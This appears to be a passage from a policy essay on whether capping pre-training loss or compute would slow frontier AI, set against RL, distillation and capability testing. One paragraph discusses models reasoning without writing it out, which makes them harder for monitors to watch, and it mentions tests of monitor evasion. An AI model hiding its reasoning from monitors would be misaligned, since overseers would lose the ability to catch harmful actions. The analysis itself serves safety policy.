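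OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, and Kaplan accepts some of its evidence. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. He answers that the models used as monitors can improve too. That seems optimistic, because even a better monitor can't read reasoning that never appears in the text, though it could still catch harmful actions.

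Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the measures listed in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*: capability tests after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. He also supports embedding outside auditors in the companies and waiting before using a new model to build its successor.

### How much would a limit on pre-training hold back?

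The measures differ in which improvements they register:

| Source of improvement | Total training compute | Pre-training loss | Capability tests after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pre-training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better pre-training methods or data | No | Yes | Yes |
| More RL | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distillation of a finished base model | Barely, unless the teacher's compute counts | No | Yes |
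| More inference after release | No | No | Only if testers allow enough of it |

A limit on pre-training compute doesn't count RL, but it could still limit RL indirectly if RL depends on the base model. The strongest evidence that it does comes from the chess experiments, where the smallest models' estimated ceilings closely followed their loss. If language models behave similarly, limiting how low loss can go would eventually limit what RL can achieve.

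Post-training could take a long time to reach the limit set by the base model. The RL-trained models in Yue and colleagues' experiments still fell far short of what their base models could solve with many attempts, so developers could make a lot of progress without improving the base model. That limit might also rise if better RL methods can build new abilities from old ones.

OpenAI's record shows how much progress a limit might fail to prevent. Suppose developers had agreed in May 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.90, just under GPT-4o's. That would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, and with them a 22-point gain on Anthropic's index in 11 months. A limit of 0.95 might have had a very different effect, because it would have blocked GPT-4, and Pachocki credits GPT-4's ability to use written reasoning with making later reasoning models possible. So the effect of a limit depends on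 whether it comes before or after the point where a new kind of post-training starts to work, and Pachocki says nobody could have predicted those points.

Kaplan's third drawback also depends on whether pre-training and RL are complements. A limit on pre-training would lead developers to spend more on RL in either case, because they could still buy more of it. But if the two are complements, each unit of RL would achieve less than it would have on a better base model. In the chess experiments this effect was only a few points, which is too small for a limit on pre-training to also work as a limit on RL, at least in the short run.

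Adding a limit on post-training compute, as MIRI proposes, would address RL more directly, but distillation would remain possible. Distillation does little harm to an agreement to slow the most advanced models, because a student can't push the frontier beyond its teacher. It is a much bigger problem for a law meant to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, because later models may need very little training compute of their own to acquire that ability.
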